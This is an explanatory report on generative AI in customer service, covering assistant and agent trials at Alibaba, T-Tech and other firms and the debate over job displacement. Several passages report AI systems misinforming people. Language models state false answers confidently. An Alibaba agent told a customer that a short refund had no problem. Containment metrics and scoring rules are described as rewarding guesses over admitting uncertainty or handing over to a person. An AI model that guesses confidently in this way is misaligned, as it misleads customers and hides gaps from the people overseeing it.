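# Does generative AI replace customer service and other office workers, or help them?

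## What does it mean for AI to replace a support worker or to help one?

Support workers do customer service by chat, phone or email. They explain bills, trace parcels, refund fares and listen to complaints. The industry calls them "agents", which can be confusing now that the word also means a kind of software. About 2.7 million Americans held customer service jobs in 2025, at a median wage of $21.53 an hour, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Customer Service Representatives*. Most employers ask for a high school diploma and give two to four weeks of training.

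Generative AI is software that produces new text, images or sound from patterns in existing data. Since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, some companies have used generative AI to suggest replies for customer support workers to send, and others have let it answer customers directly. Managers, economists and software sellers disagree about which use removes jobs, which makes workers more productive, and how much the software's mistakes limit its ability to replace workers. The same disagreement exists over other office work.

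### What a support worker does

*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how support workers handle chats at Taobao, the main shopping site of the Chinese company Alibaba. When a chat reaches a worker, a side panel shows the customer's contact details, past orders and earlier conversations, and the worker can search a library of ready-made replies by keyword. Workers take about 36 seconds on average to find out what has gone wrong, then decide what company policy allows. For common problems, Alibaba provides decision trees with a recommended reply and action at each branch. The worker then issues a refund, arranges an exchange or chases a late delivery. This may mean contacting the seller or waiting for approval from a back-end system, which is one reason the average chat lasts nearly eight minutes.

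Chat workers rarely serve just one customer at a time. Those in Ni and colleagues' study had 2.7 chats open on average and spent about three minutes of a typical eight-minute chat on other customers.

Some customers are angry, and support workers have to keep a steady tone to calm them. Researchers call this emotional labour, and Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, treat it as a separate task from solving the problem. A worker can handle a refund correctly and still lose the customer. Workers also face pressure from call targets and from supervisors who monitor their calls, both of which the Bureau of Labor Statistics mentions.

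Companies judge the outcome partly by customer ratings and partly by repeat contact, when a customer returns with the same problem within a set number of days. Ni and colleagues found repeat contact within three days after 38 percent of chats, and Wang and colleagues found it within seven days after 43 percent. Some of those customers may only have wanted to know where their refund was. Still, people handled every chat in one study and about 98 percent in the other, so the human service that AI is compared with is itself far from perfect.

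### From scripts to software that acts

Scripted chatbots came before generative AI. They sort each customer's request into one of a fixed list of issues and offer a solution from a fixed list of actions, so they can't help with a problem that nobody foresaw when writing the script. Taobao used one long before it had generative AI. During the experiment with Ni and colleagues, customers still started with that chatbot, and those it could not help went on to a person in the same chat window.

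A large language model is a program that learns from a huge body of text, such as Wikipedia, digitised books and parts of the web, to predict which word comes next. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) gives the example of "yellow", which appears near "banana" and "rubber duckie" often enough for the model to learn the connection without anyone writing a rule. Developers then fine-tune the model by training it further for a particular job, for instance on past service chats. Without following a script, the model can respond sensibly to a customer whose wording nobody anticipated.

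An AI assistant makes that ability available to the worker. The one Alibaba built in 2023 shows two lines of text during a chat, one diagnosing the customer's issue and one proposing a solution. Only the worker sees these lines, and the worker can send them with one click, edit them first or ignore them. The customer is still dealing with a person, who is responsible for what is sent.

An AI agent talks to the customer itself and can carry out steps such as a refund. Alibaba built one in May 2024 that used a language model to decide what to say and do next. A support worker supervised each chat, and a monitoring program flagged conversations that seemed to be going wrong, either because the software couldn't handle the request or because the customer was getting frustrated. The worker then took over. This handover is called an escalation, and the supervisor could also start one without a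 flag.

In August 2024, Alibaba classified only 5.8 percent of the chats in Wang and colleagues' experiment as standard enough for the AI agent. Models have improved a lot in the two years since, so that share is a poor guide to what an AI agent could handle today. Better models don't remove every obstacle, though. Ashish Nagar, who runs the customer service software company Level AI, says the problem is APIs, the connections through which an AI agent must operate many old company systems to complete a transaction. "It's the API, not the AI," he told UC Today in *AI Is No Longer Just Assisting Agents* (2026).

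A company can measure an AI agent's success by its containment rate, the share of conversations that never reach a human employee, or by its resolution rate, the share of customer problems it solves. Suppose 100 people contact an AI agent, 60 never reach an employee, and 15 of those 60 give up. The containment rate is 60 percent, but the agent has solved at most 45 problems. If the company publishes only the containment rate, it counts the 15 people who gave up as successes.

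### Why a fluent answer can be false

Language models sometimes state false things as confidently as true ones, which researchers call hallucination. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a leading model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

Their explanation starts with the first stage of training. A model can learn grammar and spelling from examples because they follow patterns, but birthdays don't, so it has to learn each one individually. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model's rate of false output is, roughly, at least twice the rate at which it would misclassify statements in a true-or-false test. For facts like birthdays, this means that if a fifth of those in the training text appear there exactly once, the model should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong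 at this stage.

Later training could teach the model to avoid the error by answering "I don't know". But most of the tests that developers optimise for give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10 percent chance of being right therefore scores a tenth of a point on average, which is more than the model would get for admitting it doesn't know.

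Nobody can work out from general knowledge whether a shop allows returns for 14 days or 30, just as nobody can work out a stranger's birthday. Companies usually give the model the policy and the customer's order along with the question. This helps, but the model can still get the rule wrong even when it has the right page. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) includes such errors in its definition of hallucination, which covers plausible language with too little grounding in the input, retrieved documents or relevant knowledge. In customer service, escalating to a person is the equivalent of saying "I don't know". A company that rewards containment, meaning conversations finished without a person, therefore risks encouraging guesses as the tests do, since a handover lowers the score and a confident guess doesn't.

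Wrong answers can cost companies money whatever the technology. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Canada's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a customer whom its website chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The law firm McMillan notes in *A Word of Caution* that it is unclear whether the chatbot used AI.

### Displacement and augmentation

Displacement means that AI takes over work so that fewer people are employed to do it, either because employers lay workers off or because they hire fewer. Augmentation means that AI increases what a worker can do while the worker keeps the task. AI agents can also augment workers, and AI assistants can also displace them.

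A job consists of many tasks, and AI rarely does all of them. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) reviews economic models in which a firm assigns each task to a person or a machine, whichever costs less. When a machine takes over a task, the firm needs fewer people for it, but the lower cost may raise output, and new tasks may appear for people to do. The same technology can replace workers in one firm and help them in another, depending on how each firm divides the work.

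An AI assistant that helps support workers can also reduce how many of them a firm needs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that an assistant at a software firm raised the number of problems workers solved per hour by 15 percent. At that rate, if the number of customer contacts stays the same, 87 people can do the work that 100 did before. The firm can reach that number without dismissing anyone, because support workers often leave and it can choose not to replace them.

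*AI’s effect on customer service headcount* (Gibson, 2026) reports a survey of 275 customer service leaders by Gartner, a business research firm. Twenty percent reported using forced reductions to reshape their workforce, and 45 percent reported a hiring freeze. Not every freeze is due to AI, and the survey figures do not separate out those that are. In an earlier survey, Gartner (2025) found that 55 percent of 321 leaders had kept staffing stable while serving more customers, and presented this as evidence that AI was augmenting jobs. AI may have augmented those jobs, and nobody in those teams lost a job to it. But some of the firms would presumably have hired more people without the software, and the survey does not count those missed hires.

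AI agents also blur the line between replacing and helping workers because they change the work that remains. Outsourcing firms in South Africa report that AI is taking the routine calls and leaving their workers the harder problems, which take longer, according to Whitehead (2026), in *AI Is Making South African Call-Centre Work Harder, Not Just Fewer*. A support worker who no longer handles easy password resets may solve fewer problems an hour while doing more skilled work. Supervising the AI agent is also a new task. On Taobao, the supervisors kept their ordinary chats, and Wang and colleagues found that they gave those chats more attention once the software had taken over some of the work.

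### The case that AI needs a person, and the case that it replaces one

One side sees AI as a fallible tool. Emily Potosky, an analyst at Gartner (2026), said in February that AI "simply isn't mature enough to fully replace" the expertise, empathy and judgment of people, and the firm predicted that half of the companies that blamed AI for cutting service staff would rehire by 2027. In a survey that Gartner published in August 2026, 87 percent of customers said companies that use generative AI for service must offer access to a person. On this view, AI handles the bulk of routine requests and people handle cases that are unusual, sensitive or going badly, and a company that cuts staff before it knows the software works will have to pay to recruit them again.

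Those who say AI replaces support workers look at individual customer contacts. UC Today argues that when software settles a problem without a person entering the conversation, it "is doing work that an agent would previously have performed", and that calling this assistance is a euphemism. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has said that customer support would be "totally gone". Human Resources Director's *AI was meant to gut the outsourcing industry. So far, it hasn't* (2026) contrasts his remark with the outsourcing sector in the Philippines, which was still growing. Nagar forecasts a smaller change, a fall of 10 to 30 percent in customer service jobs over five to ten years. He sells the software, so he has some interest in its success, but he also expects old systems and customers' distrust to slow the change.

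The two sides disagree less than their slogans suggest. Gartner's claim that AI is "not mature enough" describes the technology in early 2026 and may stop being true as it improves, while UC Today accepts that complex problems still need people. The important disagreement is over whether the hard cases, the supervision and any growth in customer contacts add up to as much human work as the software removes. Each contact that software closes is one less task for a person, but this reduces the number of jobs only if other work doesn't fill the time.

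### What each kind of evidence can show

In experiments with AI assistants, some workers get the tool before others, often at random, so researchers can measure its effect on speed and quality. These experiments cannot show whether the employer later hires fewer people. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say their study "is not designed to shed light on the aggregate employment or wage effects".

Experiments with AI agents show whether service stays as good when software talks to customers, and what happens after an escalation. But their scope is narrow. Wang and colleagues studied 647 workers at one company over 17 days of AI use, which was limited to the small share of chats that the company had judged suitable.

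Company reports and surveys do deal with jobs. The Swedish payments company Klarna is the best-known case. But firms choose what to announce and have reasons to credit AI for job cuts they would have made anyway. Kathy Ross of Gartner said in February that wider economic conditions had influenced most of the recent cuts. Surveys cover more firms, but they record managers' opinions about causes.

Employment statistics count everyone, including workers whom no company mentions, so they can show whether an occupation is shrinking. They cannot easily show why, since a weak economy or a move offshore can also reduce employment. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects 5 percent fewer customer service jobs in 2035 than in 2025, a loss of about 142,000, but its forecast reflects automation of every kind, including self-service websites and apps. To isolate the effect of AI, researchers often compare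 occupations by AI exposure, an estimate of how much of an occupation's work current AI could do or speed up. These estimates measure what is technically feasible, as del Rio-Chanona and colleagues point out, and leave out the costs, laws and habits that affect whether a firm uses the technology. An occupation can therefore have a high exposure score without losing jobs.

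## What happens when support workers get an AI assistant?

Three companies have let researchers compare support workers who had an AI assistant with those who didn't. One sells business software, one is Alibaba, and one delivers prepared meals. At all three, workers replied faster with the assistant, and the weakest or newest workers gained the most. But the size of the gain varied a lot, and at Alibaba the best-rated workers got worse.

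### How the companies tested the assistants

The software company is a Fortune 500 firm that serves small American businesses. Brynjolfsson and colleagues had data on 5,172 of its support workers, most of them in the Philippines. The workers used chat to answer technical questions about things like payroll, taxes and failed logins. A chat took about 40 minutes, and the worker spent most of that time trying to find out what was wrong.

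An outside supplier built the assistant on GPT-3, an OpenAI language model from 2020. The supplier fine-tuned it on past service chats, labeled with whether the worker had solved the problem and how long it took, and gave extra weight to the chats of top performers. Good support workers have many habits that nobody has written down, such as asking more questions before offering a fix so that they don't waste time on the wrong problem. A model trained on their chats can pick up some of these habits and suggest them to other workers. During a chat, the assistant proposed replies and linked to the firm's technical documents. It made no suggestions on topics with too few past chats to learn from.

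The firm introduced the assistant mainly in the autumn of 2020 and the following winter, and it did not choose workers at random. Each worker first had to take a three-hour online course with only two instructors and a limited number of funded places, so colleagues on the same team got the assistant at different times. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared the change in each worker's output after getting it with the change over the same months among workers who didn't have it. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effects of lasting differences between workers and of anything that affects everyone, such as tax season.

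Managers chose who got the assistant first, and the estimate does not fully account for this. Workers who got the assistant were solving 2.0 problems an hour beforehand, against 1.7 for those who never got it. If managers also picked people who were about to improve anyway, the estimate would be too high. To address this, Brynjolfsson and colleagues used the date when each worker's team first got access, which an individual worker's promise could not influence much, and found a larger effect. A small pilot that selected workers at random also gave similar results, but the firm's records of the control group were missing, so the researchers compared the chosen workers with everyone else.

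In a cleaner test, Alibaba gave its assistant to 2,895 randomly chosen workers on Taobao from 23 January to 19 February 2024 and withheld it from 3,045 others. All of them had been in the job for less than a year, and for about four months on average. Ni and colleagues found no significant differences between the groups in the four weeks before the test.

The meal company randomised when each worker got the assistant. The experiment covered 138 workers and more than 250,000 conversations, according to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's summary of the results, *The Fast-Talking AI Chat Agent*. Start dates ran from January to September 2021, and the company told each worker their date only the day before. Zhang and Narayandas's *Impact of AI Adoption on the Sentiment of Customer Service Agents* describes an assistant trained on more than 3 million service conversations. Its suggested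 replies combined an offer of help, an apology, an acknowledgement of the customer's complaint and thanks. Customers did not know that software was involved.

### How much faster, and how much better

At the software firm, workers with the assistant solved 0.30 more problems an hour, a rise of 15 percent on the earlier average of 1.97. Their chats were 3.7 minutes shorter and they could handle more of them at once, so the number of chats per hour rose by about 15 percent. The resolution rate, already 82 percent, rose by 1.3 percentage points, which is too little to distinguish from chance, and customer satisfaction did not change. Nearly all of the gain therefore came from handling more chats. In their April 2023 draft, Brynjolfsson and colleagues reported an average gain of 14 percent, and 34 percent for novices and low-skilled workers. In the published paper, they revised these figures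 to 15 percent, and about 30 percent for less skilled and less experienced workers.

The gains at Alibaba were much smaller. Workers with access to the assistant identified the customer's problem 7.9 percent faster, but their chats were only 1.1 percent shorter, or about five seconds. Customers rated these workers 0.042 points higher on a five-point scale, and the share of one- and two-star ratings fell by 1.2 percentage points from 35 percent.

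One reason for the small effect is that workers used a suggestion in only 21.5 percent of chats, and 18 percent of the workers with access never used one. Ni and colleagues therefore also estimated the effect of using the assistant, not just having access to it. They could not just compare chats with and without a suggestion, because less experienced and lower-rated workers used the assistant more.

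They used the random assignment instead. Getting access raised the share of chats in which workers used a suggestion by about 23 percentage points in the data on ratings. If access matters only through use, the whole rating gain must come from those chats, and the effect of going from no use to use in every chat is:

effect of use = effect of access ÷ increase in use = 0.042 ÷ 0.228 ≈ 0.18 points

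The same calculation gives 27.6 percent faster diagnosis and 4.1 percent shorter chats. As a check, Ni and colleagues looked at workers who had access to the assistant but never used it, and found no significant change in their results. The estimated effect of use needs some care in interpretation, because few workers used the assistant in every chat and the estimate describes only those who took it up because they were offered it. A manager deciding whether to buy such a tool would probably care more about the effect of access, which includes workers who don't use it.

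Neither estimate showed any change in how often customers came back with the same problem within three days, although they had rated the service more highly. Ni and colleagues put this down to Alibaba's rules, which did not change during the test. The assistant could help a worker explain a refund policy faster and more pleasantly, but it could not authorise a refund that the policy ruled out.

At the meal company, workers replied 22 percent faster and sent more messages, and customers' messages became more positive by the end of the conversation. The 22 percent measures reply speed, so it is not comparable with the software firm's 15 percent. A worker can reply faster without finishing more conversations in an hour.

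### Why the software firm gained so much more

Much of the variation in results comes from differences between the jobs. Technical support workers spend a long time diagnosing problems, and knowing what a better colleague would ask next can save them several minutes. On Taobao, diagnosis takes only about 36 seconds, so even eliminating that time would shorten the average chat by less than 8 percent. Waits for sellers and approvals lengthen the rest of the chat, and a suggested reply can't shorten them. Taobao's workers also kept their library of ready-made replies, so the assistant added less, at least for common problems.

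Ratings may have risen at Alibaba and not at the software firm because they had more room to rise there. A third of rated chats on Taobao got one or two stars, while the software firm's satisfaction score was already high.

How much the assistant helped also depended on the customer's problem. At the software firm, half of all chats were about payroll, taxes and account access, and the assistant shortened these by about 10 percent. It shortened chats about moderately rare problems by 14 percent, and those about the rarest by 11 percent. Suggestions add little on common problems such as password resets, which even new workers can handle, and the model had few examples of the rarest problems to learn from. The assistant helped most with problems that appeared often enough in the model's training data but that the individual worker had rarely handled.

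At the meal company, the assistant did well when customers wanted to cancel their subscription. When one customer wanted to leave because of dietary restrictions, the assistant suggested offering a plan with low-fat meals. Without it, the worker might have processed the cancellation or offered a discount. The assistant helped less with customers who had complained before. The company's new fulfilment centre kept sending out the wrong orders. The assistant found this in the company's database and helped the worker explain it, and the worker offered credits, but one customer replied that this was "not a solution".

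The Harvard Business School AI Institute concludes that mood "barely improved" in these repeat complaints. *Web Appendices for Engaging Customers with AI in Online Chats* gives slightly more favorable estimates. The assistant improved customers' mood by about 0.41 points in cancellations and 0.26 in repeat complaints, on a scale with a maximum of 2. The repeat-complaint estimate is imprecise, so it is hard to say how much worse the assistant did there. The pattern still fits the Alibaba result, in that suggestions improved the conversation much more reliably than they fixed problems that had arisen outside it.

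Fast replies could even backfire. Customers who had just failed to get help from the meal company's chatbot suspected that a worker who replied very quickly was a bot too. In those conversations, slower replies improved customers' moods. Workers used slightly fewer suggestions after the chatbot had failed to understand someone. They may have sensed that fast replies made these customers suspicious, or they may have trusted the software less themselves, but the data can't show which.

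### Beginners gain the most

Brynjolfsson and colleagues ranked the software firm's workers by a combination of speed, resolution rate and customer satisfaction before they got the assistant. With the assistant, the lowest fifth solved 36 percent more problems an hour, while the top fifth showed no significant change. Similarly, people in their first month solved 0.7 more problems an hour, while people with more than a year in the job saw no gain.

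New workers at the firm started at about 1.8 solved problems an hour. With the assistant, they reached 2.5 in two months instead of eight to ten, and passed 3 after five months. For a firm that constantly has to train new people, this faster learning may be worth more than the 15 percent average gain suggests. Industry estimates that Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite put turnover in contact centres at 60 percent a year, with each departure costing an American firm $10,000 to $20,000.

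The Harvard Business School AI Institute reports something similar at the meal company, where having the assistant was worth nearly five months of experience. It also estimates that a brand-new worker would reply about 70 percent faster with it, but that worker is hypothetical, and the estimate comes from extending a statistical trend down to zero experience. *Web Appendices for Engaging Customers with AI in Online Chats* makes a simpler comparison, splitting the workers at the median of 190 days in the job. The effect on reply time was about a third larger for the newer half, and only the newer half had a clear improvement in customers' mood.

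Ni and colleagues divided Alibaba support workers into fifths by their customer ratings from before the test. Access to the assistant raised the ratings of the lowest fifth by 0.81 points, a large change on a five-point scale. The next two fifths gained 0.19 and 0.08 points, and the fourth showed no clear change. The lowest-rated workers also used the assistant most, in 39 percent of their chats, compared with 18 percent for the highest-rated.

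These findings fit the idea that the assistant passes on what stronger workers already know. Brynjolfsson and colleagues looked for more direct evidence by measuring how similar in meaning strong and weak workers' chat messages were, on a scale from 0 to 1. The similarity rose from 0.55 to 0.61 once workers had the assistant, and the weak workers' writing changed the most. This evidence is only suggestive, because a change in what customers ask about would also change what workers write.

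### Why the best workers did worse

At the software firm, the top workers got slightly faster, but their resolution rate and customer satisfaction fell slightly. The drop in quality was larger at Alibaba, where access to the assistant lowered the ratings of the best fifth of workers by 0.28 points and raised their share of one- and two-star ratings by 7 percentage points. Their customers were also 0.9 percentage points more likely to come back with the same problem within three days. These losses offset some of the gains among lower-ranked workers, which is partly why Alibaba's average result looks only mildly positive.

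The "best" workers here were promising juniors, since the test included only people with less than a year in the job and none of Taobao's long-serving workers. After four weeks, the top fifth still had clearly higher ratings than the bottom fifth.

Ni and colleagues think the assistant disrupted how these workers handled several customers at once. Using it increased the time they spent away from a given chat by about 27 percent, mostly later in the conversation, when the assistant had nothing more to offer. Half of the time, they were dealing with the opening of another chat, the part the assistant makes easier. Their replies to the first customer slowed, and more customers came back within ten minutes. There was no clear rise in customers coming back after that, which suggests the problem was neglected conversations more than wrong solutions.

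The researchers also tested other explanations. The top workers didn't seem to get harder problems or worse suggestions. They relied on the assistant less than other workers did, didn't take longer to decide whether to use a suggestion, and didn't handle more chats than top workers without the assistant.

This makes the disruption explanation plausible, but the evidence for its central step, a rise in time spent away, is weak. The rise is barely significant at the 10% level, the loosest conventional threshold, at which chance alone would produce such a result up to one time in ten. Ni and colleagues call the evidence consistent with disruption but do not call it proof.

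Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest a different explanation for the software firm: top workers may accept decent suggestions instead of writing better replies themselves. These workers' use of suggestions grew as fast as everyone else's, even though they had less to gain. This explanation doesn't fit Alibaba well, because the best workers there used the assistant least. Both explanations could still be right, since the jobs are so different. A 40-minute technical problem benefits from original thinking, while a short chat about a refund mostly requires sustained attention.

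The supplier of the software firm's assistant trains it on the chats of top workers. If those workers increasingly send the assistant's own suggestions, it will have fewer new solutions to learn from. Brynjolfsson and colleagues saw no sign of this problem during their study. Workers who joined later, and so got a more recent version, gained about as much in their first month as those who joined early.

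### Learning or leaning on the software

A worker who does better with an assistant may have learned something or may just be copying its suggestions. Technical failures at the software firm made it possible to check. On 10 September 2020, for example, an engineer crashed the system while testing how much traffic it could take, and for a few hours nearly all chats went without suggestions. If workers had only been copying, they should have fallen back to their old speed during the outages.

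When the assistant went down, support workers' chats were still 15 to 25 percent shorter than before they had ever used it. Workers who had an outage after one month with the assistant were barely faster than they had been originally, while those who had one after three months were clearly faster. The gain appeared only among workers who had followed the assistant's suggestions closely from the start, not among those who usually ignored them.

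These estimates are noisy because outages were rare. The customers who wrote in during one may also have had different problems. Brynjolfsson and colleagues could measure only the length of these chats, so they don't know whether the workers solved as many problems. Still, the growth over time is hard to explain if workers were just copying the assistant's suggestions. The assistant made suggestions during most chats, whereas managers reviewed a few conversations a week and often just told people to be quicker.

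Alibaba's test lasted four weeks, which is too short to show whether workers learn or slowly lose skills, and Ni and colleagues leave that question open.

### Friendlier customers, and fewer people quitting

Support workers put up with a lot of abuse, and the assistant seems to have reduced it. At the software firm, customers' messages became more positive by about half a standard deviation. Before the assistant, customers asked for a manager in about 6 percent of chats, and this share fell by almost a quarter. Such requests usually mean that the customer has lost faith in the worker. Many of the firm's workers are in the Philippines and write to Americans, and the assistant made their English sound more native, which may have helped.

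Among workers with less than six months in the job, the assistant was associated with a drop in the quitting rate from 25 percent to about 15 percent. This is one of the weaker findings. A person quits only once, so the researchers could not compare the same worker before and after getting the assistant, and managers may have given it to people they expected to stay. The abstract of the 2023 draft mentioned better retention, but the abstract that Brynjolfsson and colleagues published in 2025 does not.

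Workers at the meal company rated their mood on a seven-point scale at the end of each day. Zhang and Narayandas found that the assistant's effect on mood depended on which channels people worked on. Those who only answered chats were happier with the assistant, especially the newer ones. Those who also worked on phone or email, where there was no assistant, became less happy on those other channels. Zhang and Narayandas think these workers had got used to the help and missed it. Across all workers, the assistant seemed to have made people unhappier.

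The assistant reduced bad days but also made workers less likely to say they were "very happy". In interviews, workers said that solving a customer's problem was rewarding in itself. Clicking on a suggested reply may remove some of that reward along with some of the stress.

### How old the models are

All three assistants are old by current standards. The software firm and the meal company tested theirs before ChatGPT existed, and Alibaba built its own in 2023. Today's models are far more capable, so 15 percent isn't necessarily the limit of what an assistant can do.

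It is less clear how much the gains would grow with better models. Alibaba had a newer model than the software firm but got a much smaller gain in speed, so within this range the kind of work mattered more than the age of the model. A better model should help most where the old one lacked knowledge. At the software firm, 30 to 40 percent of chats normally got no suggestions, and workers followed only 38 percent of the suggestions they received. But workers may not use suggestions just because they are more accurate. At Alibaba, workers were only about 3 to 4 percentage points more likely to use a suggestion when its diagnosis matched their own final record of the problem.

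Better models also won't remove the limits that come from the company. If the refund rules stay the same and the warehouse keeps sending the wrong meals, customers will keep contacting support. Giving the assistant more authority, such as the power to approve refunds, could change that, but it would then be close to an AI agent that handles the customer itself.

### Why these studies can't count jobs

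Each of these studies compares workers who have the assistant with workers at the same company who don't, so it measures how much each person gets done, not how many people the company employs. If Alibaba had hired 500 fewer workers because of the assistant, the comparison would have looked the same, because both groups would have been working at the same smaller company.

The comparisons also ended early, while a decision to hire fewer people could take a year or more to show up. Alibaba gave the assistant to everyone the day after its test finished, and every chat worker at the meal company had it by the end of September 2021, so there was nobody left to compare with. Brynjolfsson and colleagues' data don't show whether the software firm cut the hours the assistant saved or used them to answer more customers.

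## What happens when the AI answers customers itself?

When an AI agent answers customers itself, no worker can catch its mistakes before the customer sees them, as one can with an AI assistant. Alibaba tested an AI agent on Taobao in August 2024, six months after its trial of the assistant. Chats got shorter, but customers gave lower ratings to those the agent handled, and the results depended a lot on when a person took over.

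### How Alibaba sorted and supervised the chats

Wang and colleagues followed 647 support workers for a month. For the first two weeks, all of them worked as usual. Alibaba then gave the AI agent to 302 randomly chosen workers, and the other 345 went on handling every chat themselves. The researchers used difference-in-differences to compare the two groups.

Alibaba labelled every chat in both groups as suitable or unsuitable for the AI agent, so the researchers could compare suitable chats that the AI agent started with suitable chats that went straight to a person. Only 5.8 percent of the 680,676 chats were suitable, partly because Taobao's scripted chatbot had already handled the requests it could resolve. Nearly half of all chats were about problems after a sale, whereas 73 percent of the chats that the AI agent finished alone were about payments.

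The AI agent uses the customer's orders and earlier chats to work out the likely issue, asks questions to confirm it, and follows the same decision trees as human workers. Two monitoring programs can trigger an escalation, one when the customer's wording suggests frustration or doubts about who is answering, and the other when the customer moves on to something the AI agent can't handle. The supervisor can also watch the chat in a separate window.

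In one example chat from Wang and colleagues, a customer had paid 653 and got back only 598. The AI agent apologised, then said the refund had gone through and there was no issue with it, which didn't explain the missing money. The worker who took over found that the customer's refund request had left out a service fee, and refunded the rest.

### Faster chats, lower ratings

Suitable chats were about 15 percent shorter with the AI agent. Wang and colleagues report 16.8 percent because they treat a change in the logarithm of chat length as a percentage change, which is accurate only for small changes. Customers rated these chats 0.412 points lower on a five-point scale, a drop about ten times as large as the average gain from Alibaba's assistant. Customers rated only 17 percent of chats, but the share was similar in both groups.

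It is less clear whether the AI agent solved fewer problems. In the main analysis, repeat contact within seven days rose by 2.3 percentage points, which could be due to chance. When Wang and colleagues redid the calculation by worker and hour instead of worker and day, the rise was 2.5 points and statistically significant. A small increase in unsolved problems therefore seems more likely than none.

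The unsuitable chats, which people still handled from start to finish, became 1.8 percent shorter, and their ratings rose by 0.091 points. Workers with the AI agent switched away from these chats less often and spent about six seconds less on other customers during each one. The improvement per chat was small, but unsuitable chats outnumbered suitable ones by sixteen to one, so it was enough to offset the damage to the suitable chats. Across all chats, length fell by about 3 percent, and neither ratings nor repeat contact changed significantly.

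### Four ways a chat could end

The AI agent needed a person in 65 percent of the chats it started. To see what happened in these chats and in the rest, Wang and colleagues matched each of 11,069 AI-handled chats with one that a person had handled alone. The paired chats had the same type of problem, similar customer mood and urgency at the start, and workers with similar records.

| How the chat ended | Share of chats | Length | Repeat contact | Rating |
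|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI agent finished it alone | 35.0% | 48% shorter | No clear change | −0.86 |
| Technical escalation: the request was beyond the AI agent | 44.1% | 21% longer | No clear change | No clear change |
| Emotional escalation: the customer was frustrated or suspicious | 8.6% | 50% longer | +6.0 points | −0.93 |
| The supervisor took over without an alert | 12.3% | 10% longer | −3.2 points (weak evidence) | −0.52 |

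Technical escalations were the most common outcome and did little harm. The customer lost some time, but workers who took over a chat solved the problem as often as those who had handled it from the start, and got the same ratings. Emotional escalations went badly on every measure.

The 0.93-point drop probably overstates the harm that the AI agent did, though. The monitoring program picked out emotional escalations because the customer had become upset during the chat. The matched chats only had to start the same way, and in many of them the customer presumably stayed calm. Chats in which the customer gets upset would look worse than average no matter who handled them.

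By contrast, the chats that the AI agent finished alone had gone smoothly enough to need no handover, yet customers still rated them 0.86 points lower. These customers came back with the same problem about as often as those who had dealt with a person, so Wang and colleagues think the difference comes from how the AI agent communicates, not whether it solves the problem.

About two-thirds of the fall in ratings comes from chats with no handover, so most of it would have remained even if Alibaba had fixed every emotional escalation. This estimate is based on multiplying each group's share of chats by its change in rating, which gives a total drop of about 0.45 points, close to the 0.412 in the main analysis.

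### Why angry customers are hard to win back

Emotional escalations tended to come late in the chat, when the customer was already very annoyed. Technical escalations and unprompted takeovers came much earlier. A worker who takes over late has to solve the original problem and deal with a customer who has already explained it to software that didn't help.

Workers also tried less hard after emotional escalations, sending 8.9 messages on average, compared with 10.0 after technical ones, and replying slightly more slowly. Wang and colleagues had a language model assess the messages, and checked a sample of its judgments against those of two research assistants. Workers took the initiative in 44 percent of emotional escalations and about 57 percent of the others. In the emotional ones, they also asked fewer useful questions and offered less specific solutions, but showed just as much empathy.

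The researchers attribute this to learned helplessness, in which people stop trying because they have come to believe that their actions make no difference. Lauren Lu, one of the researchers, says in Tuck School of Business' *Even With Humans in the Loop, Agentic AI Systems Struggle* that workers put in less effort because they know how hard it is to turn a bad experience around.

This explanation may be right, but the difference in effort is modest and the evidence is indirect, since the study did not measure what workers believed. Pay may also have played a part. For ordinary chats, Alibaba multiplied the payment per chat by a quality bonus, but it paid for suitable chats by number alone, so workers lost little pay by giving up on an angry customer. Pay can't be the whole explanation, since the same rate applied to technical escalations.

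Taking over earlier seems to help. When supervisors stepped in without waiting for an alert, ratings fell by less than in emotional escalations, and repeat contact may have decreased. But supervisors chose these chats themselves and may have picked ones they thought they could rescue. A company could make the monitoring program more sensitive, but more handovers would use up more of the time the AI agent is supposed to save.

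Another option is to have some workers only supervise. They might spot trouble sooner, but they would spend all day with customers the software had already annoyed, and Lu doubts anyone wants that. They would also lose practice at ordinary cases, and the company might lose the improvement in ordinary chats, which came from workers who did both jobs.

### Newer AI agents

Lu thinks companies are still far from being able to fully automate customer service. But her experiment used a system from 2024, and the AI agents in more recent trials do a larger share of the work. Engineers ran most of these trials on their own company's software, so they have an interest in the result, although several of the trials used random assignment.

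A recent trial at the Russian technology company T-Tech compared an AI agent directly with human service. In *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows*, Borovkov, Rykov and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on records of what support workers clicked and typed. The model then proposed each next step, and workers accepted or corrected it. These decisions were used to train a second model that estimates whether a proposed step is right. The finished agent takes an important step by itself only if this estimate is high enough. Otherwise it passes the decision to a worker, who may be supervising several sessions at once.

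For seven days, T-Tech randomly assigned customers to this system or to human workers, with about 15,500 in each group. The AI agent completed 45 percent of sessions without help. Workers' time per customer fell from 227 to 139 seconds, or 39 percent. Evaluators who didn't know which system had handled a chat found no significant difference in quality.

At Taobao, 5.8 percent of chats were suitable for the AI agent, and it finished 35 percent of those, or about 2 percent of all chats. Better technology alone can't explain the gap between this and T-Tech's 45 percent. Taobao's workers received only requests that a chatbot had already failed to resolve, whereas T-Tech's comparison group had no chatbot, so people handled the easy requests too. When T-Tech compared the new system with a service that already used a scripted chatbot, the time saving was only 16 percent.

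The model was still weakest at writing to customers. Workers accepted 92 percent of its proposals to transfer a chat, but only 51 percent of the messages it drafted. Some rejections were a matter of taste, since T-Tech's reviewers judged 37 percent of all rejected proposals acceptable. Borovkov and colleagues report evaluators' quality scores but not customers' ratings, so it's hard to know whether customers noticed the difference, as they did on Taobao.

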